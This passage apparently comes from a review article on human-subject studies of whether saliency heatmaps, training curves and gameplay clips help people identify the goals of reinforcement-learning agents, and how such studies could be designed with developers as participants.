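Participants did two main tasks. In the first, they described each agent's strategy and selected up to three objects that mattered most to it, gaining points for right choices and losing points for wrong ones. In the second, they chose which of two agents they would want to play on their behalf.

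| Task and clips | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Score for picking objects, random clips | 1.50 | 0.73 |
| Score for picking objects, important clips | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| Better agent chosen, random clips | 54% | 65% |
| Better agent chosen, important clips | 70% | 71% |

Adding heatmaps did not significantly improve any of these results, though the increase from 54 to 65 per cent was close to significant (p = 0.062). The score for written descriptions of strategy was also higher when important clips had heatmaps (2.13, compared with 1.50 without them), but this difference was not quite significant either (p = 0.088).

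With random clips, heatmaps may have made people worse at picking the important objects. Huber and colleagues tested only for an improvement and got a p-value of 0.965, so a test for harm would have given about 0.035. The apparent harm could be due to chance, since this was one of several comparisons, but the evidence for it is at least as strong as the evidence that the maps helped.

The choice of clips mattered more. Important clips significantly improved the object scores, both with and without heatmaps. People who saw important clips also named the agent's specific goal more often, while people who saw heatmaps more often mentioned that the agent relied on the area around its own character. The researchers concluded that heatmaps help people understand an agent's attention and clips help them understand its intentions. "Goals" would be a safer word than "intentions", but the conclusion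 fits the later survey, in which people also did best when they saw the agent play.

### What a developer could do differently

Most participants in these studies were not specialists, and they had much less information than a developer, who can compare several agents on the same frames, follow the curves through training, modify the game and look up the reward function.

Experience may also help. In pilot studies, Huber and colleagues noticed that people who knew reinforcement learning or deep learning found heatmaps easier to interpret. When an agent had not yet learned what was important and its map was spread over many areas, some other participants thought the agent was good because it seemed to be considering more information.

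The 2025 survey offers little support for this. The 39 participants with some experience of AI got 33.0 per cent of their answers right across all four kinds of explanation, compared with 36.2 per cent for the other 61. But participants counted as experienced if they had ever studied or implemented AI, so the result is weak evidence about people who train agents for a living.

Testing people on single frames is also fairly close to normal practice. Beylier and colleagues point out that researchers have typically made maps of one agent on a few frames and interpreted them by eye.

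Curves would cover many more frames, but they would not solve the problem in the corridor example. They add up the relevance on the ghosts, and the total could be the same for an agent that flees from ghosts and one that runs into them. Knowing the reward function could even mislead a developer. One who knew that the CoinRun agents had trained to collect coins would probably have taken relevance near the coin as a sign that the agents were looking for it.

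Comparing an agent with controls trained on a different reward is more promising. In Beylier and colleagues' custom Pong, agents relied more on the second ball when returning it also earned a point. The researchers could measure this difference because they had trained agents with and without that reward. The comparison worked because the two rewards concerned different objects. It might not distinguish the agents trained to survive from those trained to lose a life, since both depend on the ghosts. A developer could tell these agents apart without a map, by placing a ghost nearby and watching which way each one goes.

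Few studies have tested tools with people who build agents, and the two described here did not measure whether heatmaps help those people identify an agent's goal. *DRLViz* (2019) describes a visual tool for examining an agent's decisions and memory. Three experts explored it for 35 minutes each, then answered questions about its usefulness. The researchers treated the experts' observations as hints for further study and did not score them for accuracy.

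*Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (2024) used a more objective test, but for a different problem. Fifteen people who worked on reinforcement-learning systems looked for faults planted in a program, such as a failure to update part of the network on schedule. They first had 15 minutes without RLExplorer, and the researchers then counted how many more faults they found with it. This order favors RLExplorer because the participants had already spent time studying the program.

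Researchers could combine the strengths of these studies. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) suggests training agents on unusual goals or on parts of a larger goal, then testing whether people can identify them. In such a test, all participants could be developers who receive recordings of play and a log of each agent's actions, and half the developers could also receive heatmaps and training curves. Some agents should have learned something other than what their reward was meant to teach, since a developer who can look up the reward function needs help mainly with those agents.
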